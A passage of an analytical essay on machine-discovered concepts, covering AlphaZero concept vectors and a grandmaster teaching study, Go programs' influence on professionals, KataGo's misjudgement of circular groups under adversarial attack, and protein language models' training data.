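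Schut and colleagues put the "unit" in their definition into practice by minimising the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which favours vectors that rely on few activations. Taken literally, the formula has a useless solution, because a vector of zeros satisfies every inequality and has the smallest possible norm. A working version has to exclude it, for instance by requiring the chosen line to score higher by some fixed margin.

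Chess players often choose a move to prevent something. The chosen line should then contain less of the concept than the rejected line, so Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality. They ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them may have been arbitrary. They also include rejected lines that branch off at later moves, which adds inequalities and makes an accidental fit less likely.

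To focus on sophisticated ideas, Schut and colleagues generated 1,308 self-play games and kept only the 3,974 positions where the final network and an earlier version preferred different moves. The earlier version was 75 rating points weaker but already very strong, so whatever caused these disagreements emerged late in training.

Schut and colleagues first checked the method on known concepts. They found a vector for each concept from labelled examples, then measured how often its inequalities held for new examples, where guessing would succeed half the time. In layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, the inequalities held 99% of the time for the presence of a given type of piece, 92% for strategic themes from a standard collection of puzzles, but only 76% for Stockfish's concepts. When they pushed the network's activations along the vector for a strategic theme, AlphaZero solved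 more puzzles on that theme. Such vectors can therefore influence its play, though the experiment covered only themes that people had already named.

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

The search produces many vectors, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some or many of them represent known concepts or apply to only one position. The researchers used two filters to reduce the number.

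The teachability filter uses an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. For each vector, Schut and colleagues collected prototypes, which are positions where the vector's inequalities hold for AlphaZero's chosen line and a rejected one. As the student, they picked the latest version of the network whose choice of best move matched the final network's in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the prototypes to match the final network's move probabilities, then tested it on prototypes it had not seen.

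In the plotted examples, student networks learned more from prototypes than from other positions in AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of ordinary self-play. Training on prototypes also improved its choices in unrelated positions more than training on unrelated positions did, so some of the benefit must have been general chess skill rather than knowledge of the particular concept.

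Schut and colleagues report that 97.6% of the concepts were filtered out at this stage. They give this figure alongside the rule for choosing a student, so it is unclear how many concepts were removed because a student tried and failed to learn them. The figure therefore does not measure the share of AlphaZero's concepts that are unteachable.

The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. Schut and colleagues took 17,184 positions from each source, ran them through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations. They first counted the independent directions in each set of activations, a number called the rank. For example, two activations that always rise and fall in proportion contribute only one direction. They treat the rank as a rough proxy for the number of concepts in the games.

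| Source of positions | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Maximum possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than human games, a difference of about 5%. The gap is smaller at layer 23, which is in the part of the network that produces move probabilities. The raw inputs for the two sets of games have almost the same rank, which suggests that the gap does not come from a greater variety of piece arrangements in AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues therefore searched for new concepts in these two layers.

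The rank is still a crude measure. It counts a direction whether or not that direction means anything in chess, and it does not show which directions are missing from the human games. To judge individual concepts, Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions in each set of activations:

novelty(v) = ‖v − best fit from human games‖² − ‖v − best fit from AlphaZero's games‖²

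A positive score means AlphaZero's games give the better reconstruction. The result can depend on how many directions the reconstruction may use, so the researchers tried various numbers and kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Together, the two filters would leave 17 or 18 of every 1,000 vectors.

In this comparison, "human" refers only to positions from human games as AlphaZero's network represents them, not to what the players were thinking or what chess books teach. The filter might therefore classify as new an idea that grandmasters know well but seldom get the chance to play. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which probably makes them easier to rebuild from those games than from human ones.

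### The grandmasters' scores

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Dommaraju Gukesh and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All hold or have held world championship titles. Schut and colleagues thank them by name but do not say which player earned which score. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase, and different players studied different concepts.

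1. In Phase 1, the player had two hours to choose a move in each position and write down the reasoning behind it.
2. In Phase 2, the player had one hour to study the same positions together with AlphaZero's preferred continuation and a few alternatives.
3. In Phase 3, the player had two hours to solve new puzzles based on the same concepts.

The players worked at home. They saw no names or descriptions of the concepts, and the puzzles had no labels showing which ones shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes gave the wrong reason for it. Schut and colleagues randomly divided the puzzles between Phase 1 and Phase 3.

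| Grandmaster | Correct in Phase 1 | Correct in Phase 3 | Published gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42% |
| Second | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25% |
| Third | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16% |
| Fourth | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6% |

The last row is slightly inconsistent, because a rise from 6/16 to 7/15 is 9 percentage points, not 6. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues give the fourth player 38% and then 44%, which fits 7/16. Either the 15 is a mistake or one puzzle dropped out after they had calculated the percentages.

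All four players improved. Together they gave 13 correct answers out of 52 before the teaching and 24 out of 51 after it, a rise from 25% to 47%. If every answer were an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement would be about 4 to 40 percentage points, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

That calculation treats the answers as independent, but each player contributed at least 24 of them, and puzzles on the same concept share whatever makes that concept easy or hard. It also treats the puzzles in the two phases as equally difficult. Nearly half of the additional correct answers came from the first grandmaster, who started with none correct. The other three went from 13 correct out of 40 to 19 out of 39, and the confidence interval for that change includes zero.

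Players did better on 8 of the 13 concepts after the teaching, the same on 3 and worse on 2. If teaching had no effect and scores were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would happen about 11% of the time.

Schut and colleagues report a mean gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call this statistically significant. The mean matches the table, which shows 11 additional correct answers over 13 concepts, but the standard error looks too small. Scores rose on 8 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. For changes in that pattern that total 11, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least about 0.32. The mean would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of 7, which is still some evidence of improvement but much weaker than the published figures imply.

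### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

On one concept, correct answers rose from none out of four in Phase 1 to two out of four in Phase 3. Its first example is an opening position in which White has a bishop to bring into play. The grandmaster chose 9.Be3 (bishop to e3 on White's ninth move), which follows the usual advice to develop pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero chose 9.Bg5, which moves the bishop further forward.

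Black can drive the bishop away from g5 by moving a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. White has used two moves to put the bishop on a square it could have reached in one, but Black has also used a move. The position is now the same as after 9.Be3, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

The difference matters in the following line. Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black then moves a knight to g4, uncovering an attack on the queen by the bishop that was behind the knight. White leaves the queen to be captured and takes the knight with a pawn. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop takes that bishop.

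White has given up a queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. With Black's pawn on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and White has the better position, but Schut and colleagues judge that White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, compares the two positions and also finds that the advantage switches sides.

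Schut and colleagues acknowledge that players have long used bishop moves to provoke weaknesses of this kind. They think the new element may be the queen sacrifice, since people usually sacrifice a queen for an immediate gain such as checkmate, whereas here White continues developing pieces. But the sacrifice is only one possible continuation, and it does not occur in the main line that AlphaZero calculated. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster explained the value of 9.Bg5 without mentioning the queen, saying that the pawn on h6 makes one of Black's plans less effective and gives White's pawns a target.

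The second example of the same concept looks quite different. AlphaZero plays a quiet queen move, 21.Qd2, which stops a black knight from advancing and prepares to push a pawn to b4. The pawn move would expose White's king on b1, and the grandmaster called the plan "not natural". In Phase 3 the same player found AlphaZero's move in two new positions. Both were bishop moves that do not depend on a queen sacrifice or an exposed king. One forces a black rook into a passive role, and the other discourages White from advancing a pawn.

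Schut and colleagues describe the idea shared by the four positions as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, using tactical weaknesses. This description fits all four, but it would also fit much of ordinary grandmaster chess.

### A concept that the player did not learn

Another concept involves accepting a material disadvantage in exchange for space and active pieces. In its Phase 1 example, White is a pawn down, and AlphaZero advances a pawn to g4, on the same side as White's king. The grandmaster found this move and understood the general plan, but not AlphaZero's follow-up, which was to place the queen on g2 and advance the pawns slowly.

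In Phase 3, AlphaZero's move was 18.a4, another pawn advance. The grandmaster considered it but rejected it because Black could move a rook to c5 and try to keep the extra material. In AlphaZero's calculation, the rook is badly placed on c5, and White pushes the a-pawn twice more to damage Black's pawn structure.

Schut and colleagues conclude that the grandmaster probably did not learn the concept, and suggest that learning it may take more examples. They think AlphaZero gives more weight than people do to space and activity, and less to material and king safety. But the grandmaster had relied in Phase 1 on the idea that space can compensate for material, so the Phase 3 error seems to be a misjudgement of how much compensation White had in one position.

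The Lichess post makes a broader version of this criticism, arguing that people often know a concept and notice it in a position but still reject the right move because they miss something later in the calculation or struggle to weigh several ideas against each other. If so, a wrong answer in Phase 1 is poor evidence that the player lacked the concept. The grandmasters also solved a quarter of the puzzles in Phase 1, before any teaching, and the fourth player solved 6 out of 16, so at least some of these supposedly machine-only ideas were already within their reach.

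### Other explanations for the improvement

The grandmaster experiment had no control group. When Schut and colleagues taught the student network, they compared the concept puzzles with other positions from AlphaZero's games, and those positions also produced some improvement. A second group of grandmasters could have spent Phase 2 studying AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, or solving more puzzles without seeing any solutions. Without such a group, nobody can tell how much of the rise from 25% to 47% depended on the chosen concepts.

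Practice with AlphaZero's style could produce a similar rise. After an hour with its solutions, a player may notice that it often plays a quiet move instead of a direct attack, and start looking for quiet moves everywhere. Schut and colleagues concede that the teaching may have primed the players to search for complex and counterintuitive moves in general. They reply that top grandmasters do this routinely and should be less susceptible to such priming than weaker players. This is a reasonable reply about searching for surprising moves in general, but it is less convincing about learning which kinds of surprising moves to expect from AlphaZero.

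A better test would teach a player some concepts and then measure improvement on those concepts and on others. Schut and colleagues did something like this with student networks, which improved more on concepts related to the one they had studied than on unrelated ones. A similar result in people would be much stronger evidence that they had learned specific concepts.

Phase 1 and Phase 3 also had to use different puzzles, since players could have remembered solutions they had already seen. Random allocation prevents a systematic bias, but with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one set could easily be harder than the other. Giving half of the players the sets in reverse order would have balanced any difference.

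The scoring rule may have understated what the players knew. Schut and colleagues observed that in Phase 3 the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which did not count as correct. The researchers also did not require AlphaZero's move to be clearly better than the alternatives when selecting puzzles, because that would have favoured tactical puzzles over strategic ones. They list one puzzle, a drawn endgame with several equally good moves, as a shortcoming of this selection method.

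In another puzzle, AlphaZero's move was arguably the wrong one for a human. Playing Black, AlphaZero forced a draw by advancing a pawn to g4. The grandmaster called this "practically definitely a wrong move". He pointed out that other moves carried no risk and would have given a human opponent chances to make mistakes. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so it has no reason to prefer a difficult draw to an easy one. If a concept depends on assuming a perfect opponent, it is relative to the learner's goal, and a player who ignores it may understand the position just as well.

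These scoring problems apply to both phases, so they make the scores noisier but don't explain why the scores rose. Priming and practice are more serious because they could raise scores even if nobody had learned any of the 13 concepts.

### New ideas or new combinations

Even if the players learned from AlphaZero's examples, it is hard to say what they learned. Schut and colleagues admit that the common element in the 9.Bg5 and 21.Qd2 puzzles may not be clear to a human reader. One reader of the post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* had the same difficulty and asked what the concept was. The post's author described it as a mixture of easier concepts.

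Schut and colleagues used a graph to try to relate the new concepts to familiar ones. It links two concepts if the presence of one helps predict the presence of the other. The 9.Bg5 concept is linked to space and to recapturing material, both of which fit the puzzles. But the full graph contains 29% of all possible links, so a link to a familiar concept does little to identify a new one.

The players did not find all of AlphaZero's ideas equally new. They described some as "something new" and admired a knight's retreat to its starting square. In another position, a grandmaster wanted to sacrifice a bishop for an attack, whereas AlphaZero made a modest pawn move that kept control of the centre. After seeing the analysis, the player called AlphaZero's choice technically strong but "within [the] human perspective".

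Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero often applies ideas in different situations than people do. Human players learn rules of thumb, such as developing their pieces before moving any twice, that limit which ideas they consider in a given position. AlphaZero did not learn those rules. In one position, White's queen and rooks are aimed at the black king, and most players would continue the attack. AlphaZero brings the queen back to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board, which Schut and colleagues say is the only way to keep White's advantage. Any grandmaster knows how to regroup pieces, but the one who faced this puzzle captured a pawn with a rook instead.

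On this reading, people and AlphaZero share most of their basic concepts but combine and weigh them differently. The "threats" score in the probing study can be read the same way. Schut and colleagues would still count a reliable new combination as machine-only knowledge, and they warn that describing any new concept in words will make it sound like old ones. This is a fair point, but it means the claim of novelty depends mainly on the comparison of games inside AlphaZero's network.

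### Criticism and related work since publication

No one appears to have published a replication with grandmasters as of October 2026. AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, so outside researchers cannot repeat the search for concept vectors, although Schut and colleagues have released the puzzles. They withheld individual answers to protect the players' privacy, so others cannot reanalyze the scores puzzle by puzzle. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) mapped 84 chess studies from 2023 to 2026 and found that explanation and collaboration between humans and AI were among the less explored topics. Lomasov and colleagues note that Schut and colleagues examined only standard chess positions, so nobody knows whether the concepts would carry over to shuffled starting positions.

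In the closest recent experiment, *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) approached the problem from the human side by asking language models to explain why the chess engine Stockfish 18 rates one move above another. Each explanation consists of motifs, which are short programs that check whether a position has some property. A useful motif should be present in positions that follow from the better move and absent from those that follow from a weaker one.

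Press and Golubev also test each motif on near misses, where play begins with the better move but a later mistake loses the advantage. In one example, the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the good positions from the bad ones but was also true of a near miss, which showed that the pawn was incidental to the advantage. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups of positions. When eight language models proposed motifs directly, their average scores ranged from 3% to 17%. The scores rose to between 17% and 30% when the models first built a collection of general motifs by testing their proposals on 200,000 positions.

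Many of the motifs in these collections are familiar, such as being ahead in material or having both bishops. Their low scores fit the suggestion that short, nameable ideas capture only part of what makes a strong engine's move better. The scores may also be low because the models chose motifs poorly, since picking the best of all their selected motifs in hindsight raises the score to 66%. Either way, the language models learned from human writing, so their motifs cannot show which concepts would arise without it.

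Fifteen titled players compared explanations from the two methods. They preferred those based on the tested collections in 60% of 232 responses, but the confidence interval just includes 50%. Two players judging the same question agreed only 63% of the time. Experts evidently differ about what makes a position good even when the explanation is in plain language, so it is harder to establish what a grandmaster has learned from AlphaZero's moves alone.

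Near misses would also improve the grandmaster study. AlphaZero's concept applied in all of its puzzles, so a player who had merely become bolder about unusual moves could score well. A player who had learned the concept behind 9.Bg5 should also recognise a similar position where provoking the pawn achieves nothing and the natural 9.Be3 is better.

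## Go: what players learned from machines and what machines missed

The chess study followed four players for a few hours. Go offers a much larger comparison, because professionals began training with superhuman programs after 2016 and archives hold their games from before and after. Go also has the clearest known case of a concept that amateurs use correctly and superhuman programs don't.

### The game and its concepts

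Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. Stones do not move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A threat to do this on the next move is an atari.

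Players have built many concepts on these rules, and the most important is life. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it even by moving first. The usual way to live is to enclose two separate empty spaces, or eyes, because the opponent would have to fill both and can fill only one at a time. Life does not appear in the rules, but they determine which groups are alive, so life is a good candidate for an objective concept.

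A ladder is a chase in which the attacker repeatedly puts a group in atari, leaving it with one liberty. Each time, the defender adds a stone to reach two liberties, and the attacker takes one away. The zigzag can cross the whole board, and the group usually escapes only if a friendly stone lies in its path. Beginners learn ladders early. Stronger players also study joseki, standard corner sequences that people have refined over centuries.

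### AlphaGo Zero's order of learning

The move-choosing network in AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through self-play. AlphaGo Zero began with random play and used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how it was trained, using the same cycle of search and self-play that AlphaZero later used for chess. Its designers gave it the rules, a network whose layout matched the grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing important. It played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, then won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

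The self-play games show roughly when different kinds of knowledge appeared:

| Training time | What the games contained |
|---|---|
| 3 hours | Greedy captures, much like a human beginner's |
| 10 hours | A weak corner move as the most common corner play |
| 19 hours | The basics of life and death, influence and territory |
| 47 hours | The 3-3 invasion, a joseki common among professionals, as the most common corner play |
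| 70 hours | Several battles at once and a balanced result |

Silver and colleagues also recorded when five human joseki first occurred in self-play. The program later replaced the human version of the 3-3 invasion, in which a player takes a corner by placing a stone on the third line from both edges, with a variation that professionals had not known. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an interview in which David Silver says that the program also replaced the knight's-move pincer, another human joseki, and that top professionals now study the program's own sequences.

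Silver also says in the interview that AlphaGo Zero found all the joseki people played, but the published timeline shows only five. A first occurrence is modest evidence, since the program played 25,000 games in each round of training and a sequence had to appear only once to count. The frequencies are more informative, and they show that the program adopted at least one standard human sequence before moving on to others. A joseki is also only a preference among moves, like a choice of reply to the Ruy Lopez in chess.

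Silver and colleagues also compared AlphaGo Zero with a network of the same design that learned from human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. The researchers suggest that self-play may have led to a qualitatively different strategy, but a different strategy need not mean different concepts.

AlphaGo Zero learned to handle ladders surprisingly late, after openings, endgames, capturing races and influence, although people teach ladders to novices. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo, another self-taught program, often misplayed them. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, receives input that includes a map of the stones a ladder can capture, so its skill with ladders is little evidence of what self-play alone would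 produce.

The likely reason is that a ladder is easy for a person but hard for this kind of network. A person follows one line of forced moves across the board. The network, like AlphaZero's in chess, needs many layers to connect a fight in one corner with a single stone in another. DeepMind (2017) described the program as accumulating thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days, but it did not acquire that knowledge in the order humans did. How early a learner discovers facts about a position, such as whether a ladder works, depends on the learner.

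### Move 37

Schut and colleagues cite AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee as machine-only knowledge. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it towards the edge. Players learn to do this on the third or fourth line from the edge, because pressing from higher up usually concedes too much territory below. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line. Commentators were astonished, and some players wondered whether the operator had misplaced the stone. According to press reports, AlphaGo calculated a probability of about one in 10,000 that a human would play the move.

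Move 37 is weak evidence about self-taught concepts because AlphaGo had learned from human games. Its estimate that a human would play the move one time in 10,000 also depended on those games. The move is only a single example, and describing it takes no new concept, because players already knew what a shoulder hit was. AlphaGo used one where the usual rule of thumb forbids it, much as AlphaZero regrouped its queen where a grandmaster would have attacked. AlphaGo Zero's corner variations are less famous but are a better example of novelty without human data.

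### How professional play changed

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured what professionals gained from such programs. They took more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, KataGo chose its own preferred alternative and estimated the chance of winning after each:

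decision quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

A move that matches KataGo's scores 100%, and a move that lowers the chance of winning by three percentage points scores 97%. Average move quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016.

To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that produced a sequence no earlier game in the archive contained. These novel moves began to come earlier after 2016, although a growing archive should push them later. The researchers then estimated how quality depended on the period and on novelty, allowing for differences between players and between move numbers:

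| | Change in quality after superhuman AI | Gap between novel and other moves, before | Gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other moves | +0.60 points | – | – |
| Novel moves | +1.11 points | −0.61 points | −0.09 points |

Before 2016, a professional's novel move, the one that first departed from known play, lowered their chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points more than an ordinary move did. Afterwards this difference almost disappeared. Small improvements add up over a game, since 0.6 points on each of the 30 moves a player makes in the first 60 comes to 18 points. Most of that total comes from ordinary moves, because a game has only one novel move by this definition. The results therefore show that novel moves improved more than ordinary ones, but not that novelty caused the general improvement.

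Players could have achieved all this by memorising what a program plays. Shin and colleagues tested that explanation in several ways:

- About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice. The quality of these moves rose too.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that was new to the archive. Quality still rose for moves 21 to 50.
- Quality rose for replies made just after an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.
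- Adding 600,000 moves from KataGo's games to the archive, as if they had come before 2016, hardly changed the rise in novelty. If players had mainly been repeating the program's discoveries, many of their novel moves should have stopped counting as novel.

These tests make it very unlikely that professionals only memorised whole games from the first move. They are less effective at ruling out that players memorised parts of games. A board position at move 30 may be new as a whole but contain a familiar corner, where a player can repeat a program's joseki without knowing why it works. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may also be its second choice, or another program's first choice. And because the tests use KataGo to measure move quality, some of the measured improvement could be agreement with biases that such programs share.

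In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how much the fates of different groups and contested areas depend on one another, which they call tension. They calculated it by adding random stones to the board and recording which areas changed ownership together in KataGo's predictions. When tension is high, one move can affect several unsettled fights. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension rose towards the level of the self-taught program Leela Zero.

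Compared with players before 2016, modern professionals place stones slightly closer to the previous move and touch enemy stones more often, whereas the mixed group of tournament programs in the study does the opposite. These simpler statistics suggest that professionals did not merely imitate the look of computer play. Cerioli and colleagues interpret the rise in tension as a change in how players coordinate the whole board, which is closer to learning a concept than to copying moves.

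The timing weakens that interpretation. Tension began to rise around 2008, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals, and eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee. Cerioli and colleagues suggest the search-based programs of that period as a possible explanation, but they have no direct evidence that professionals learned to play this way from those programs. High tension also isn't in itself a sign of skill. Beginners' games have more of it than professionals' games because beginners leave many small fights unresolved.

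The Go studies have far more data than the chess teaching experiment and found a much clearer improvement, but they can't show which concepts the players acquired.

### Human commentary and network activations

In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) looked for human terms in Go-playing networks. They used about 458,000 comments that volunteer reviewers had written on 9,524 games, instead of programming each concept. They trained linear probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position would contain each of the 30 most common Go terms.

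The study compared a network that had learned to imitate human moves from 228,000 games with the self-taught ELF OpenGo. Each score in the table is the probability that a probe, given a random position whose comment contains the term and another whose comment doesn't, ranks the first higher. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Term | Meaning | Imitation network | Self-taught network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
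| Ko | Repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | Move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Force | Demand an immediate reply | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Across all the words, the two networks' scores correlate at 0.97. Terms that are easy to predict from a network that imitated people are also easy to predict from one that never saw a human game, as expected if the convergence argument is right.

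However, the correlation may depend as much on how reviewers use the words as on the networks. Reviewers use "pincer" for one recognisable corner pattern, while "force" has everyday meanings that depend more on the reviewer than on the board. Any two competent networks would then score high on "pincer" and low on "force". Reviewers also leave out the obvious, so the comment on a position full of eyes may not mention them. When Tomlin and colleagues wrote explicit rules for cuts, eyes, ladders and walls, the average scores rose to 0.96 and 0.98. But probes could read these patterns from the early layers, close to the raw board. The commentary terms were easiest to read from later layers, which is better evidence that the networks had computed something related to them.

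ELF OpenGo also illustrates why detecting a concept in a network doesn't show that the network can use it. Probes scored very well on a set of patterns that included ladders, even though the program is known for misplaying ladders. A probe for the presence of a ladder doesn't test whether the network can predict who wins it. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), a study of language models that play Go, warns more generally that a model may be unable to apply a concept that researchers can decode from it.

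### Circular groups

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program purely to beat the Go program KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges one kind of group.

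The group is a chain of stones that forms a closed loop around enemy stones. Human players judge it as they would any other group. It lives if it has two eyes or can win the race to capture its neighbours, and otherwise it dies. When such a group was in danger, KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game. Often the estimate fell sharply only one move before the capture, although an amateur would have seen the danger and saved the group.

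People can exploit the weakness too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. Other players have since used the same weakness to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and several other programs.

KataGo systematically misjudges whether some large groups are alive, and an enormous amount of search does not remove the error. This differs from a tired player who understands life but miscounts the liberties of a large group. KataGo's developer suggested that networks of this type learn a local method for deciding whether a group is alive, which fails on some large groups. If so, the network has a substitute for the human concept of life. The substitute and the concept agree on nearly every group that arises in normal play, so a probe that used only normal games could show an almost perfect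 match.

The activations give some support to this account. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, with the loop closed in one and open in the other. The activations were similar up to the 25th layer, but a few sets of them differed strongly in the 26th. Later training against circular attacks changed the same activations in a similar way. The network therefore appears to distinguish closed loops from other groups, although the human concept of life makes no such distinction. This evidence is a correlation from one pair of positions, so it shows where in the network the fault occurs but doesn't explain it.

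### Attempts at repair

Training on more examples only partly fixed the problem, which suggests that the network lacked more than examples. KataGo's developer began adding circular positions to its training in December 2022, at first in 0.08% of self-play games and later in a few tenths of a percent. The improved networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024), and one of them won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, still by using a circular group.

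Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough repair, with nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a weakness and KataGo then learned to beat it. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final network, still won 81% of games when the network searched 512 positions per move. It won only 4% when the network searched 4,096 positions, so the training had helped. But the last adversary from the nine rounds won 42% of games even when the network searched far more deeply.

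The new attacks varied the size of the loop, its place on the board and the stones inside it. People find these differences slight and defend equally well against all of them. A novice who has heard the explanation once can apply it to loops of any size, but the retrained networks could not generalize in this way. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent circular shapes. The activation study suggests a slightly different explanation, that the network registers the loop but has no general concept of life that covers it.

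The third repair tested whether the network's architecture caused the weakness. KataGo's network combines information from neighbouring points, which might make large loops hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues replaced it with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and trained it by self-play to the level of top human players. The transformer lost 78% of games to an adversary that had adapted to it, and it misjudged circular groups even on 11 × 11 boards. The usual architecture therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although a deeper transformer might do better.

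That leaves self-play as a likely cause. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same weakness, so neither side exploits the mistake and the games do little to correct it. Human players face opponents who reason differently. They also learn an explicit rule, based on eyes and liberties, for whether a group is alive, and they can apply it to shapes they have never seen.

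The rules of Go decide whether the circular group is captured, and KataGo loses by the standard it was trained on when it gets this wrong, so the failure doesn't make life a merely human concept. But it does weaken the inference that a concept is objective because different programs agree on it. Several separately trained programs made the same misjudgement, and their similar training methods explain this better than anything in the structure of Go.

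## Protein sequences: features with and without names

Go programs that train by self-play produce their own games, so a mistake they all make can go uncorrected. Protein language models instead learn from sequences that evolution produced. Biologists have also spent decades labelling those sequences, which gives researchers a large human ontology to compare with a network's.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, with a different letter for each kind, and call each position in the chain a residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does, such as speeding up a chemical reaction or carrying ions through a membrane.

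Most of the studies below examine ESM-2, a family of transformers that learn by filling in gaps. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, describe the procedure. It hides about 15% of the residues in each sequence, and the network gives each possible amino acid a probability at each hidden position. Training minimises the average of

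−log₂ p(aᵢ | visible residues)

where aᵢ is the amino acid that really occupies position i. Giving all 20 kinds equal probability costs about 4.3 bits per hidden residue, while giving the correct one a probability of one half costs 1 bit.

The sequences come without shapes, functions or labels, but information about shape and function helps a network guess missing residues. In collagen, the amino acid glycine occurs at every third position, so a network that detects the pattern can fill in a missing glycine. Residues far apart in the chain may touch once it folds, and a change to one often survives only if the other changes to fit. Their letters therefore vary together across related proteins. Function also helps because changes to the residues that carry out a reaction rarely survive. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) give the example of the enzyme subtilisin, whose three catalytic residues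 are at positions 137, 168 and 325 but lie side by side in the folded protein.

A network could also make good guesses by memorising which letters are common in each family of related proteins. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) cites evidence that these networks mainly store patterns of residues that changed together during evolution, and learn little of the physics of folding. If so, they are learning about proteins that evolved on Earth, and some of the regularities they find may come from shared ancestry instead of chemical necessity. A network trained on proteins from another planet might still form the concept of a helix, but nothing in its data would lead it to form the concept of a particular family of Earth enzymes.

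### How people shape the data

People decide which organisms to sequence, and they have studied humans, laboratory animals, crops and disease-causing microbes far more closely than most other organisms. Laboratories also usually sequence DNA rather than proteins. Software then finds the genes and translates them into protein sequences, so the human concept of a gene has shaped the data before training begins.

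Filtering also changes the data. ESM-2's training database, UniRef50, groups sequences that are at least 50% identical, which stops thousands of near-copies of a well-studied protein from dominating. A different cut-off would change which patterns are common enough to be worth learning. Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026) reports that Biohub, a research institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released a newer model, ESM-C, in May 2026. Biohub trained it on about 2.8 billion sequences from across all of life, a much broader sample but still limited to what people have collected.

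The autoencoder that researchers use to read the network has its own training data. Simon and Zou used five million random proteins from UniRef50. Setlur and colleagues used Swiss-Prot, a database that experts have checked by hand, so their autoencoder may favour patterns found in well-studied proteins.

These choices affect how often a pattern appears in a network's training data, but they don't mark binding sites or helices in the sequences. Their influence is weaker than that of the labels used to train an image classifier.

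### Matching features to annotations

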